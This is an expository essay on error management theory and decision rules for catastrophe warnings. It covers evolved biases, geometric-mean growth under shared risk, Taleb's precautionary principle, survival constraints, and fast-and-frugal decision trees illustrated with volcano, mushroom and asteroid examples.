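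In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle consider someone who sees a long thin object in the grass. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes, stepping back from a stick costs 1 unit, and failing to step back from a snake costs up to 50. If both mistakes cost 1 unit, she should step back only when the evidence fits a snake at least nine times as well as a stick. If missing a snake costs 50, she should step back even when the evidence fits a stick more than five times as well. Haselton and Nettle describe the stick in this second case as over five times more likely, but that leaves out the nine-to-one starting odds. With those included, she should step back even when a stick is about 50 times as likely as a snake.

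The theory doesn't always predict alarm. If snakes are rare and nearly harmless, ignoring them is the less harmful error, and a habit of dismissing a whole class of dangers could evolve.

The best evidence for such biases comes from the senses. John Neuhoff and his colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables and asked people to judge the sounds. Listeners thought a sound getting louder was moving faster than a matched sound getting quieter, and was closer when both were the same distance away. This bias makes people get ready too early for an approaching object, which is usually better than getting ready too late. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, cites a similar finding that people see approaching spiders as moving faster than approaching balls or ladybirds.

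The evidence about beliefs is weaker. Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit to a relationship, because an ancestral woman whose partner abandoned her with a child lost more than one who waited. In their survey of 217 students, women rated men's fear of commitment at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, while men rated other men's at 4.0. This difference fits the prediction, but the survey couldn't show which group was right.

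Fox also cites studies in which women past menopause and women keen to find a committed relationship didn't show this bias. He thinks people learn such doubts from their own circumstances. He accepts that people may inherit biases in what they see and hear, but thinks the case for inherited biases in belief can be criticised as a "just-so" story, an explanation that sounds right but nobody can test.

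### Cautious beliefs and cautious actions

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) criticises error management theorists for often treating cautious behaviour as proof of exaggerated belief. A person with accurate beliefs can be just as cautious by acting at a lower probability of danger. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives the example of a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Someone can take this bet knowing that she will almost certainly lose a dollar, because it is worth about $99 on average.

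Anyone who lowers the threshold for acting on a danger and also exaggerates the danger counts the harm of a miss twice. If Nesse's animal runs when the chance of a lion is 1%, and also overestimates every chance tenfold, it will run when the real chance is 0.1%. It then uses 100 calories to avoid an average loss of 10.

McKay and Efferson conclude that a distorted belief helps only if something prevents an accurate one. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues replied in *The evolution of error* that several things might. Brains can't track all the relevant odds and consequences, and a built-in bias might need fewer resources, work faster, or evolve more easily from existing traits. A better system might also have been unable to evolve because every intermediate step would have left animals worse off. These are reasons biased beliefs could have evolved, but showing that they did takes separate evidence.

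That evidence is hard to get. In one experiment, people searched for fruit in a computer game and guessed whether the next spot would have any. They expected streaks, though the results were as random as coin tosses. McKay and Efferson pointed out that no guessing strategy could beat any other in this game, so the players lost nothing by betting on streaks and may not have believed in them. They suggested alternating between two biased coins, one favouring heads and the other tails, so that anyone who bet on streaks would lose money.

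In a later experiment by Efferson and colleagues, when one error had worse consequences than the other, people made the less serious error more often. A cue meant to trigger an inherited tendency to see someone's intentions behind events had no detectable effect on their choices. This result fits the view that people can be cautious without a special bias in belief, though one failed cue doesn't disprove the tendency.

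Someone who dismisses a warning because she thinks it improbable may be right about the probability but wrong about the threshold for acting on it. McKay and Efferson describe an airport guard who estimates that 99% of terrorists, and 20% of other passengers, wear clothes that make them look Muslim. If he searches passengers only when they are more likely than not to be terrorists, he will search nobody, even if he believes that one passenger in ten is a terrorist. He makes far fewer errors than a guard who searches everyone in such clothes, but McKay and Efferson call his rule "completely worthless" because it never distinguishes terrorists from other passengers. His estimates are reasonable, but combining them with a 50% threshold leads him to the dismissal rule.

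Someone who wants to change his mind can therefore accept his estimate of how likely an attack is and ask what he would lose by being wrong.

In *Fear and Overreaction*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls facing a similar choice when a hotel fire alarm woke him one night. He stayed in bed because serious hotel fires are very rare and he didn't want to walk down ten flights of stairs into the cold. If avoiding the walk was worth $25 to him, and he valued his life at the American figure of $12.5 million, he was right to stay only if the chance that staying would kill him was below 1 in 500,000. The chance may have been that low, but the rarity of hotel fires doesn't show how many alarms are false. One reader replied that he had once stayed in bed too, until he smelled smoke and heard the fire trucks.

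### Why averages mislead when losses multiply

The calorie losses of the animal in Nesse's example can be added up because it can replace them later. But a population grows in proportion to its size, so each period's growth multiplies what the previous period left, and a population that falls to zero can't recover.

Suppose a population can follow one of two rules. Under rule A, it dismisses every warning and spends no resources on responding, so it grows 5% a period, but each period brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Under rule B, it heeds warnings and grows only 2% a period, but the catastrophe never kills anyone. A's average growth factor is 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395, or about 4% a period, so A grows faster on average.

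After 100 periods, the average population under A is 48 times its original size, compared with seven times under B. The average for A combines a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being about 130 times as large with a 63% chance of being extinct. Fewer than one population in 100 lasts 500 periods under A, but the average keeps rising because the rare survivors are so large.

The geometric mean describes a single population's growth over a long time better than the arithmetic mean does. For n periods, it is the nth root of the product of the growth factors. For example, a population that grows 60% in one period and shrinks 50% in the next has an arithmetic mean growth of 5% a period, but ends up at 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its original size. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, which means a loss of about 11% a period.

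For B the geometric mean is 1.02. For A it is

1.05^0.99 × 0^0.01 = 0,

because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The table shows what happens if the catastrophe under A leaves some people alive.

| Share of the population killed | Average growth under A | Long-run growth under A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.05% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 3.96% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 3.95% | extinction |

The average hardly changes from row to row. If about 6% of the population survives each catastrophe, A and B grow equally fast in the long run, and if more survive, A grows faster. So a population that dismisses every warning and suffers repeated catastrophes can still outgrow a more careful one if enough people survive each time.

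Some desert plants give up average growth to avoid a total loss. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen showed why an annual plant's seeds shouldn't all sprout at once. Suppose each seed that sprouts produces four new ones in a wet year and none in a dry year, and one year in ten is dry. If every seed sprouts, the average growth factor is 3.6, but the first dry year kills the whole line. If half the seeds stay in the soil and survive, the average falls to 2.3, but the line more than doubles each year in the long run. In a later study of Arizona desert plants over many years, the ecologist Lawrence Venable found that the species with the most variable success kept more of their seeds dormant.

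It doesn't follow that everyone should maximise the geometric mean. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1979 that a long horizon doesn't by itself give an investor a reason to do so. Someone who cares only about the average, and accepts that she will probably be ruined, makes no mathematical mistake in choosing A. Someone planning for only ten periods has a 90% chance of getting through them.

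### Risks to one person and risks to everyone

A is fatal only because the same catastrophe strikes everybody. Suppose instead that each person who follows A has an independent 1% chance of dying childless. Of every 100 who escape, 95 leave one successor and five leave two, so growth among them is again 5%. The table starts with 1,000 people.

| Rule | Population after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| A, with separate risks | about 48,000, almost certainly |
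| A, with one shared risk | a 37% chance of about 130,000, and a 63% chance of nobody |
| B | about 7,200 |

Both versions of A have the same average. When the risks are separate, about ten people in 1,000 die childless each period, and the others have more than enough children to replace them. Even a group of ten would have only about a 1 in 9 million chance of ever dying out. When everyone shares the risk, a group of 1,000 is as likely to die out as a group of ten, and either will die out if it follows A for long enough.

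The economist Arthur Robson argued in 1996 that natural selection should therefore make people more wary of shared risks than of individual ones. A lion usually eats one animal at a time, so Nesse can reasonably work with averages. The owner of 1,000 pillow shops can too, because the profits from the other shops cover the few lost to robbers each year. The queen can't, because her subjects all live on the same volcano and so share the risk of an eruption.

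But selection can favour A for a long time before the shared catastrophe arrives. If equal numbers of people start by following A and B, A's followers outnumber B's by 18 to 1 after 100 quiet periods. Selection worked the same way on the queen's advisers, whose careers depended on quiet years.

Whether the few remaining followers of B can save the population depends on the danger. If B's followers have boats and A's don't, an eruption kills 95% of the islanders and the rest start again. But if the Brookhaven collider had destroyed the Earth, people who feared it couldn't have protected themselves by keeping away. A cautious minority dies with everyone else in a case like that unless it can persuade the majority or stop the danger on its own.

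### Taleb's argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and four colleagues proposed a policy that treats ruin differently from other losses. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for harms that people can recover from, but not for ruin, because nothing is left afterwards to offset the loss. They also stressed that small risks accumulate. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 7,000 times is more likely than not to be ruined.

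Taleb's group therefore wanted to put the burden of proof on anyone proposing an action that might cause irreversible global harm. They limited this to harms that could spread through a whole system. They left small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because an accident would do local damage, but they opposed genetically modified crops, which grow all over the world and could spread their genes. They compared the argument that the crops might prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

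Accumulated risk is a strong argument against the dismissal rule. The queen's advisers can correctly say each year that their silence is 99.9% safe, but a dynasty that followed their advice for 3,000 years would have a 95% chance of facing an eruption unprepared. Anyone who defends the rule as a policy has to count all the occasions on which the queen will use it.

However, ruin becomes certain only if the risk stays high enough. If a new technology carries a 1% chance of ruin in its first period, and people learn enough to halve the risk each period, the total chance of ruin is only about 2%, however long they use it. An experiment that runs for ten years and then stops also has a limited total risk.

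Precaution can also be ruinous. If heeding every warning shrank a population of 1,000 by 1% each period, fewer than one person would be left after about 700 periods.

Genetically modified crops illustrate Tetlock and colleagues' argument that much still depends on judging which dangers are credible. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that the crops were worse for human health than conventional ones, or that they had caused environmental problems. As Taleb's group could correctly reply, a clean record is weak evidence against a rare global disaster, since 20 harmless years alone can only put an upper limit of about 14% on the yearly risk. But the dispute is about biology, and the mathematics of ruin can't settle it. Biologists also know a good deal about how genes and crops behave, and the group's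 critics say that nobody has described a believable way for these crops to ruin the planet.

Humanity also can't avoid every risk of ruin. Suppose natural hazards such as asteroids have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year, giving humanity an expected future of about 100,000 years. A technology that added a yearly risk of 1 in a billion would shorten that by about ten years, while one that added 1 in 1,000 would cut it to about 990 years. The geometric mean is zero in all three cases, so comparing it doesn't separate a small added risk from a disastrous one. Losing ten years would still matter a great deal, but working out whether a technology is worth that loss takes the kind of cost-benefit analysis that Taleb's group wanted to set aside.

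### Dangers too large for natural selection

Natural selection works through differences in who survives and reproduces. Impalas run from noises because the ones that didn't run left fewer descendants. A catastrophe that killed every human would have left no survivors to pass on a fear of it. Selection therefore can't have made people sensitive to dangers that would have ended the species, for much the same reason that the historical record contains no human extinctions.

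Disasters that wiped out whole bands of people but spared others could have had some evolutionary effect, though probably a small one, because an eruption that comes once in 1,000 years strikes about one generation in 40, and people who live far from the volcano never face it.

Even fears that suited the past may not suit the present. Schneier notes that birds in a zoo's aviary still startle as though there were hawks about. People may have the opposite problem with a new danger and feel no fear at all. Whether they feel calm or terrified about an engineered virus, they can't rely on evolved instinct to judge the danger, so they have to look at the evidence about the virus.

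## What should count as success for a heuristic

Natural selection favored rules that helped their users leave more descendants. People who choose a rule on purpose have to decide what they want from it, and the most accurate rule may not serve them best. Bullock and Todd, in *Made to Measure*, imagine two professors who advise students choosing between job offers. One is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, but the more accurate professor may be wrong about the choices that matter most, while his colleague is wrong only about trivial ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 choices are important, and a mistake on one of them does 10 units of harm, while any other mistake does 1. If the more accurate professor gets exactly those 20 wrong, his advice does 200 units of harm. His colleague's 30 trivial mistakes do 30, so students would be right to ask the colleague.

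Doctors are in a similar position. Mistaking a case of flu for something else usually does little harm, while overlooking meningitis can kill the patient. Some wrong diagnoses do no harm because the illness the patient has and the one diagnosed have the same treatment.

### What researchers on heuristics measure

Psychologists who study ecological rationality usually judge a heuristic by its speed, its accuracy and its frugality, meaning how little information it needs. Todd and colleagues value speed because time spent on one decision isn't available for anything else. Deciding to dismiss every warning is as fast and frugal as possible, and so is deciding to heed every warning, because neither requires any thought or information about a particular warning.

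In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton mostly measure success by accuracy on new cases. The tests they report used 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, and counted all wrong answers equally. A heuristic called take-the-best checks clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that separates the two options. It used 2.4 clues on average, against 7.7 for a standard statistical method, but got more of the new cases right.

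In one of their examples, though, the size of an error matters. It compares 14 sophisticated investment methods with the simple rule of dividing money equally among the available funds. The simple rule ranked first of the 15 on one measure of risk-adjusted returns and fifth on another. On both measures, a large loss lowers the score more than a small one.

Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, describe a tournament in which ten strategies played simple games against each other, sometimes with up to 80% of the payoffs hidden from the players. The organisers scored each strategy by its average winnings and by how it did against the worst opponent it could meet.

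So these researchers count errors by number when the task is to answer questions and by cost when it is to win money. They also consider harm when they defend heuristics. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, point out that optical illusions rarely do any harm outside the laboratory, and they think psychologists who compared errors of judgment to these illusions should have concluded the same about those errors. If errors should be weighed by the harm they do, a disastrous one should count heavily against a heuristic.

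Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, propose a general measure:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability.

Applicability is the share of the intended cases in which a method gives an answer. Ecological validity is the method's average score on the cases it answers, with lower scores for predictions further from what happened. Cognitive success is the product of the two, so a method that answers half the questions and averages 90% on those has a cognitive success of 45%. The queen's advisers, who answer "no eruption" every year, have a cognitive success of 99.9%.

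But Schurz and Hertwig also treat decisions as predictions about which action will turn out best. If the advisers' task is to predict how much harm staying on the island will do, their error in the year of the eruption is as large as the disaster. The formula doesn't settle whether to count errors by number or by size, because it doesn't specify what the advisers are supposed to predict.

### The case for accuracy

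To score a rule by accuracy, a person only has to know which warnings came true. Two islanders who disagree about how bad an eruption would be can still agree on the score. Nobody can change the score by exaggerating the stakes. A threat from Pascal's mugger counts as one false warning no matter how many people he threatens to harm.

There is also a statistical argument for crude rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton divide a method's prediction error into three parts:

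total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging a method's answers over many samples of data. Variance is how much those answers change from one sample to another, and noise is the variation nobody could have predicted. When data are scarce, variance often causes most of the error, so a crude rule can predict better than a flexible one. Someone who dismisses every warning has zero variance, because she gives the same answer whatever the data.

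A screening rule learned from rare disasters could have high variance. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 warnings, one of which was true. Its officials have noted 20 yes-or-no features of each warning, such as whether it came from a university, and none of them is related to whether a warning is true. If each feature appears in half of the warnings, the one true warning will have about ten of them, and each of those ten will seem to have a perfect detection rate. A test built from them would do no better than chance at identifying the next true warning.

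This argument is a good reason to distrust tests derived from one or two catastrophes. It is a weaker objection to a test based on how volcanoes work, which volcanologists can check on hundreds of other volcanoes. Heeding every warning also has zero variance, so the argument is no help in choosing between that policy and dismissing every warning.

Accuracy is not a neutral measure, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, argues that successful prediction is valuable because it helps with almost every practical purpose. That is usually true, but never forecasting a tornado would be more accurate than Finley's tornado forecasts and would not help anyone decide when to shelter.

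Finally, people can inflate accuracy by counting more cases, as in the example of the lifeguard's frequent pool checks. If the queen's advisers gave a verdict every hour instead of every year, their accuracy would rise, but the eruption would kill just as many people.

### The case for expected loss

If the queen judged her advisers by expected loss, she would count the harm from eruptions, the cost of preparing for them, and the time and effort that a heuristic saves. Hourly verdicts wouldn't help the advisers, because a correct "no eruption" doesn't change the total.

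If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the most accurate policy also has the lowest expected loss. Expected loss can favour either blanket policy, so using it doesn't require deciding beforehand whether to be for or against caution.

Expected loss works best for someone who faces many separate risks, like the owner of 1,000 pillow shops. It is less reliable when one loss could make recovery impossible, which is why biologists often prefer the geometric mean. Anyone who can convince people that the stakes are enormous can also manipulate it. But the most common objection is that nobody knows the probabilities and losses needed to calculate it.

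### When nobody knows the probabilities

Hertwig and colleagues trace this objection to the economist Herbert Simon, who complained that standard theories of choice require people to list every possible outcome, rank them and give each a probability. People often have only some of this information, and Simon thought they should look for a decision that is good enough.

Gigerenzer makes the same point with a distinction between small and large worlds, which he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as roulette, the player knows every option, outcome and probability. In a large world, some of these are unknown, and surprises can happen. Savage helped to found modern decision theory, but thought that nobody could plan even a picnic by following it completely. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a mind built from simple heuristics doesn't need complete knowledge, and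 works well when samples are small and the future may change in unforeseen ways.

The investment contest supports them. The sophisticated methods based their estimates on ten years of monthly share prices, but none could consistently earn more than equal division, which required no estimates. If that much data isn't enough to plan a portfolio, a calculation about a catastrophe that has never happened deserves even less trust.

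In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a similar objection about AI, arguing that estimates of the chance that it will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They said that forecasters of AI extinction, unlike astronomers who study asteroids, have neither a suitable reference class nor a well-tested theory. In their view, these forecasters therefore fall back on personal judgment, and expressing that judgment as a number makes it look more precise than it is.

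The usual reply is that a government that declines to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to act. If a response would cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe it would prevent, a government that rejects it is acting as though the chance were below 0.1%. Refusing to estimate the chance hides this assumption and makes it harder to criticise.

This reply doesn't prove that a made-up number is better than none. Officials may reject a response because they distrust the whole calculation, without believing the chance is low. But they still need a reason to prefer doing nothing, and not knowing the probabilities isn't one.

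Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without probabilities. Apply them to a response that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100:

- A person who wants the least bad worst case compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 100, and heeds the warning.
- Someone who treats the two possibilities as equally likely compares 1 with an average of 50, and also heeds it.
- Someone who wants to limit her regret compares having wasted 1 with having lost 99 that she could have saved. She heeds it too.

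These rules are much too cautious, since anyone following them would also pay the mugger. They do show that complete ignorance is a reason to heed warnings when responding takes little money or effort.

A defender of the dismissal rule also can't make full use of the objection. Her main argument, that warnings of catastrophe are almost never true, is a probability estimate. If nobody can say how likely a new warning is to be true, she can't say that it is 99.9% likely to be false. If past false warnings do tell her something about its chances, other people can use them to calculate expected loss.

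Many heuristics for large worlds also take the stakes into account. One strategy in the game tournament treats all of an opponent's moves as equally likely and picks the action with the highest average payoff. Dividing money equally among funds protects an investor from ruin if one fund collapses. People who use these rules ignore probabilities they can't estimate, but someone who follows the dismissal rule also ignores how much she could lose.

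Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be useful on balance even if the risk were negligible. Their objection is strongest against expensive measures that would be worthwhile only if the risk were, say, 10% rather than 1%.

### The case for a survival constraint

Under a survival constraint, a person first rules out every policy with too high a chance of an irreversible miss, then ranks the rest by expected loss or simply by cost. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of reactor core damage as a safety benchmark.

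Suppose the queen hears one warning a year, one in 1,000 is true, and nobody would survive an eruption that she had dismissed. If she uses the strict, medium and loose cutoffs described earlier, her choices look like this:

| Policy | Chance of an irreversible miss in 100 years | False alarms in 100 years | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every warning | 9.5% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Strict cutoff | 4.3% | about 1 | 99% |
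| Medium cutoff | 2.0% | about 5 | 95% |
| Loose cutoff | 0.5% | about 20 | 80% |
| Heed every warning | 0% | about 100 | 0.1% |

If she won't accept more than a 1% chance per century, only the last two policies are left. She should then choose the loose cutoff, because it brings far fewer false alarms.

With this method, she doesn't have to decide whether the end of her people is 10,000 or 10 million times as bad as an evacuation. Nobody can change her decision by naming a bigger catastrophe either, because she counts every irreversible loss the same. She needs to know roughly how likely such a loss is, but an upper bound is enough to show that a policy is acceptable.

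Bullock and Todd tested something close to this in a computer simulation of foragers. Each forager met 100 mushrooms from a database of 8,124, of which 48% were poisonous, and could eat each one or reject it for a safe but mediocre food. It checked yes-or-no clues, such as whether the mushroom smelled, until one of them determined its choice. The program copied the rules of the best-scoring foragers into the next generation, with occasional random changes, and repeated this 5,000 times.

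Bullock and Todd ran the simulation with four scoring systems. One gave a point for each correct decision, two added points for edible mushrooms and deducted them for poisonous ones, and in the fourth, eating any poisonous mushroom killed the forager and reduced its score to zero. They collected 93 of the best rules, and only two appeared under more than one system. Rules that evolved when poison wasn't fatal did badly when it was fatal, because foragers using them occasionally ate a poisonous mushroom and made up for it by eating many edible ones. The best rules for the fatal version accepted no poisonous mushrooms and rejected only about one edible mushroom in ten.

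They also tried a rule resembling take-the-best, which ranked the clues by how reliable they were across all the mushrooms. No single clue was perfect, so in the fatal version its users treated every clue as a reason to reject and rejected every mushroom. Its users survived but scored poorly. In the two versions where poison only reduced the score, the same method led them to eat everything, and they did no better than chance. Survival is a sensible first test of a heuristic, but if it were the only test, the best policy would be to heed every warning.

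The foragers were lucky that the clues, taken together, were good enough to rule out every poisonous mushroom and still leave plenty to eat. Real evidence about catastrophes is rarely that good, so a person who accepted no chance of an irreversible miss would usually have to heed every warning. She has to accept some risk, and she can't use the method to decide how much.

The limit also implies a judgment about stakes. By moving from the medium cutoff to the loose one, the queen accepts about 15 more false alarms a century to reduce the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. This minimises expected loss only if an eruption is at least 1,000 times as bad as a response. Her choice also depends on the period she considers, because a 0.5% chance per century adds up to about 14% over 3,000 years.

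A fixed limit has the same weakness as Monton's cut-off for small probabilities, because it treats policies on either side very differently. Someone who uses a limit should look more closely at two policies that are both near it.

The limit has to cover irreversible losses from heeding warnings as well as from dismissing them. Petrov's superiors could have ended up in a nuclear war by heeding a false warning or by dismissing a real one. If no policy stays below the limit, the best they can do is choose the policy with the lowest chance of disaster.

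### When the correction comes too late

People usually come to trust a heuristic because it has worked. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe feedback as one way people select heuristics, since success makes them more likely to use the same one again. If a security guard ignores noises and thieves empty the shop, his employer can learn from the failure and change the rule the next morning.

Someone who dismisses every catastrophe warning can't learn from an irreversible miss, because the only event that could show her the rule was wrong also prevents her from using a better one. Until then, each false warning she dismisses makes the rule look better, and her record is perfect whether the danger is imaginary or merely rare. If a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, for example, ten quiet years are 99% as likely as they would be if it were extinct, so she learns almost nothing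 from them.

Even where recovery is possible, people learn slowly about rare events. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos point to experiments in which people choose differently depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. Those who learn from experience tend to choose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they are, partly because they may never have seen one. Someone who tries a gamble 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 1% chance on each try.

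The simulated foragers learned from fatal mistakes only as a population. Each population had 1,000 members, so about five million foragers lived over 5,000 generations, and those with better rules replaced those that died of poison. Shop owners and small towns can also learn from what happened to others, but no humans would be left to learn from human extinction.

Someone who screens warnings is in a better position than someone who dismisses them all, because she can learn from the true warnings she heeds. A test that catches 80% of true warnings will catch four, on average, before its first miss, whereas someone who dismisses every warning misses the first true one. If the islanders evacuate four times and an eruption destroys the empty village each time, they have good reason to think that the test can detect some true warnings.

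Other evidence can partly replace feedback. The queen could study near misses, compare her volcano with similar ones or test her advisers with planted signs. But if she follows the dismissal rule, she won't look at this evidence. The evidence may also become outdated. Schurz describes changing environments as a dilemma for ecological rationality, because a heuristic that suits one environment may not suit the next.

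### All warnings, or only the irreversible ones?

Whether the dismissal rule suits its environment depends on which warnings that environment contains. Suppose someone receives 10,000 warnings in her life, and one in 1,000 is true. Responding always prevents the loss, and she counts the burden of each response as 1. Of the warnings, 9,900 concern recoverable losses of 50 each, and the other 100 concern irreversible losses, which she counts as 100,000 each.

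| Policy | Expected loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 10,495 | 99.9% |
| Heed everything | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Heed only warnings of irreversible loss | 595 | 98.9% |

Dismissing the 9,900 ordinary warnings is a good policy, and those warnings provide nearly all the evidence that the rule works. But almost all the expected loss comes from the other 100. She can avoid that loss by heeding those 100, which would lower her accuracy by one percentage point.

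Schurz and Hertwig measure a method's success over the cases its users intend it for, and they don't allow anyone to raise the score by narrowing those cases to the "easy ones". A hammer doesn't fail because it can't drill holes, but someone who uses it to drill can't defend it by pointing to the nails it has driven. Similarly, a person who applies the dismissal rule to warnings of extinction should show that it suits those warnings.

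Separating the two groups has its own problems. If people respond more readily to warnings of irreversible loss, campaigners will start describing every danger as irreversible. Anyone sorting warnings should therefore ask what would prevent recovery, however the warning is worded. Warnings of irreversible loss might also be true much less often than ordinary ones. In the example, heeding them stops being worthwhile if fewer than one in 100,000 is true. Establishing a rate that low from past failures would take an enormous number of cases, so a sceptic would need other evidence.

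### Which measure suits which warning

Accuracy is a reasonable measure when people can recover from either kind of error and both kinds do about equal harm. A commuter deciding whether to drive or cycle can judge rain forecasts by their accuracy if getting wet annoys her about as much as driving on a dry day. Accuracy is also useful for comparing forecasters on questions where both answers are common, as in many forecasting tournaments.

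Expected loss is a better measure of success when people can recover from either kind of error but one kind does much more harm, as with burglaries, icy roads and most storms. It also suits a government protecting many people from separate dangers, even though each death is irreversible for the person who dies. The government can estimate how many lives a policy would save and change the policy if the estimate was wrong. Someone deciding about her own life may reasonably want a stricter limit on risk.

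When a single miss could destroy a community, or all of humanity, there is a good case for first applying a survival constraint, which limits the probability of that outcome, and then using expected loss to choose among the remaining policies. Dismissing a warning is still acceptable if the best evidence puts the danger far below the limit. Someone who dismisses a warning after examining that evidence isn't following the rule of dismissing catastrophe warnings as a class.

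Some disagreements about these measures are about facts, such as how often similar warnings are true, whether a response would work and whether anyone could rebuild afterwards. Better evidence should bring people's answers closer together, though perhaps not soon.

Other disagreements are about values and would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Schurz and Hertwig distinguish these from factual disagreements with the example of roasting meat. A cook can be right about the best temperature, but whether to roast meat at all depends partly on what she thinks of eating animals. Two islanders may likewise agree that the loose cutoff leaves a 0.5% chance of disaster per century and still disagree about whether that is low enough. One may care more about people who haven't been born, and the other may have to leave his crops every time the alarm sounds.

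They may also disagree about who should get to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. This is a serious objection to forcing the whole island to evacuate because of a disputed estimate. But if the queen does nothing, she exposes the islanders who take the warning seriously to a risk they haven't accepted, and those without their own boats can't opt out of her decision.

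## Rules between dismissing everything and heeding everything

The dismissal rule is appealing partly because it takes no time or expertise. But a rule can be almost as simple and still separate some warnings from others. Paramedics who reach a disaster with more injured people than they can treat may use a system called START to decide who needs help at once and who can wait. A paramedic first checks whether the person can walk, and anyone who can has to wait. For the rest, she checks whether they are breathing, how fast, whether their blood is circulating properly and whether they can follow simple commands. At the first bad result, she marks that person for immediate treatment and moves on.

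Psychologists call a rule like START a fast-and-frugal tree. It asks yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. For each question except the last, one answer leads to a decision and the other to the next question. For the last question, both answers lead to a decision. In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) tested such trees on ten real data sets and found that they predicted new cases about as well as regression and random forests, two standard statistical methods that usually need more information.

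### How the exits set the balance of errors

Some emergency-room doctors have used a decision tree with three questions to decide where to send a patient with severe chest pain. If a particular part of the patient's heart trace has changed, he goes to the coronary care unit. If not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is his main complaint, and sends him to an ordinary bed if it isn't. If it is, she checks for five other danger signs and sends him to the unit if she finds any of them.

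In *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (2011), Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer kept these questions in the same order and changed only which answers ended the process. Three questions give four possible trees. Under the strictest, a patient goes to the unit only if all three answers point to danger, while under the most lenient, one such answer is enough. In data on 89 patients, the doctors' own tree and the most lenient tree both caught everyone who needed the unit, but the most lenient raised many more false alarms.

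Luan and colleagues proved that the first exit matters most. If two trees have the same questions in the same order, the one that heeds at the first question where their exits differ will have detection and false-alarm rates at least as high as the other's, whatever exits come later. This is because the other tree can go on to heed only cases with a "yes" to that question, and the first tree has already heeded all of those.

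The order of the questions mainly affects how well a tree separates true warnings from false ones, and the most informative question should usually come first. Order makes no difference in the strictest tree, which requires a yes to every question, or in the most lenient, which requires a yes to any one of them, because the result is the same in any order.

They then scored a right answer at plus 10 points, a false alarm at minus 10 and a miss at minus 50. The most lenient tree scored best, with the next most lenient close behind. When they swapped the two penalties, the most lenient tree came last by a wide margin. A person therefore needs only a rough idea of which error is worse to choose a good tree. A much more elaborate method weighed all the evidence and the burden of collecting it. In one simulation where misses carried the heavy penalty, it needed about 1,500 past cases to do as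 well as the two best trees, which is more cases than anyone has for catastrophes.

However, Luan and colleagues assumed that true and false cases were equally common, whereas true warnings of catastrophe are much rarer than false ones. The next table shows what happens when only one warning in 1,000 is true. It assumes three questions that each get a "yes" for 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, independently of each other. It also assumes that a response costs 1 and always works.

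| Warnings heeded | Detection rate | False alarms per 1,000 warnings | Cheapest policy if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | less than 17 |
| Those with three yeses | 51% | 8 | 17 to 251 |
| Those with a yes to the first question and at least one other | 77% | 72 | 251 to 1,000 |
| Those with a yes to the first question or to both others | 93% | 232 | 1,000 to about 4,000 |
| Those with any yes | 99% | 488 | about 4,000 to 64,000 |
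| All | 100% | 999 | more than 64,000 |

True warnings are much rarer here than in the simulation, so the penalties that favoured the most lenient tree there would favour dismissing every warning here. But when the penalty for a miss is more than 17 times the penalty for a response, one of the four trees gives a lower total penalty than dismissing everything. None of the trees has more than three questions.

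### Three questions for a catastrophe warning

A tree for warnings of catastrophe might look like this:

1. Does the warning name a mechanism that would cause the catastrophe? If not, dismiss it.
2. Do independent experts take it seriously? If so, heed it.
3. Would the loss be irreversible? If so, heed it. If not, dismiss it.

A preacher who has worked out the date of the Rapture from scripture fails the first question. The warning about the asteroid Apophis passes it. Late in 2004, astronomers gave Apophis almost a 3% chance of hitting the Earth 25 years later (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). The mechanism was clear, because Apophis is more than 300 metres wide and its orbit seemed able to make it collide with the Earth. The experts were also the ones giving the warning, but several groups of them could check the orbit separately.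 The tree therefore leads to heeding the warning without reaching the third question.

The warning was false, but heeding it had mostly meant searching archived images. Within days, astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery and used the extra positions to rule out the collision.

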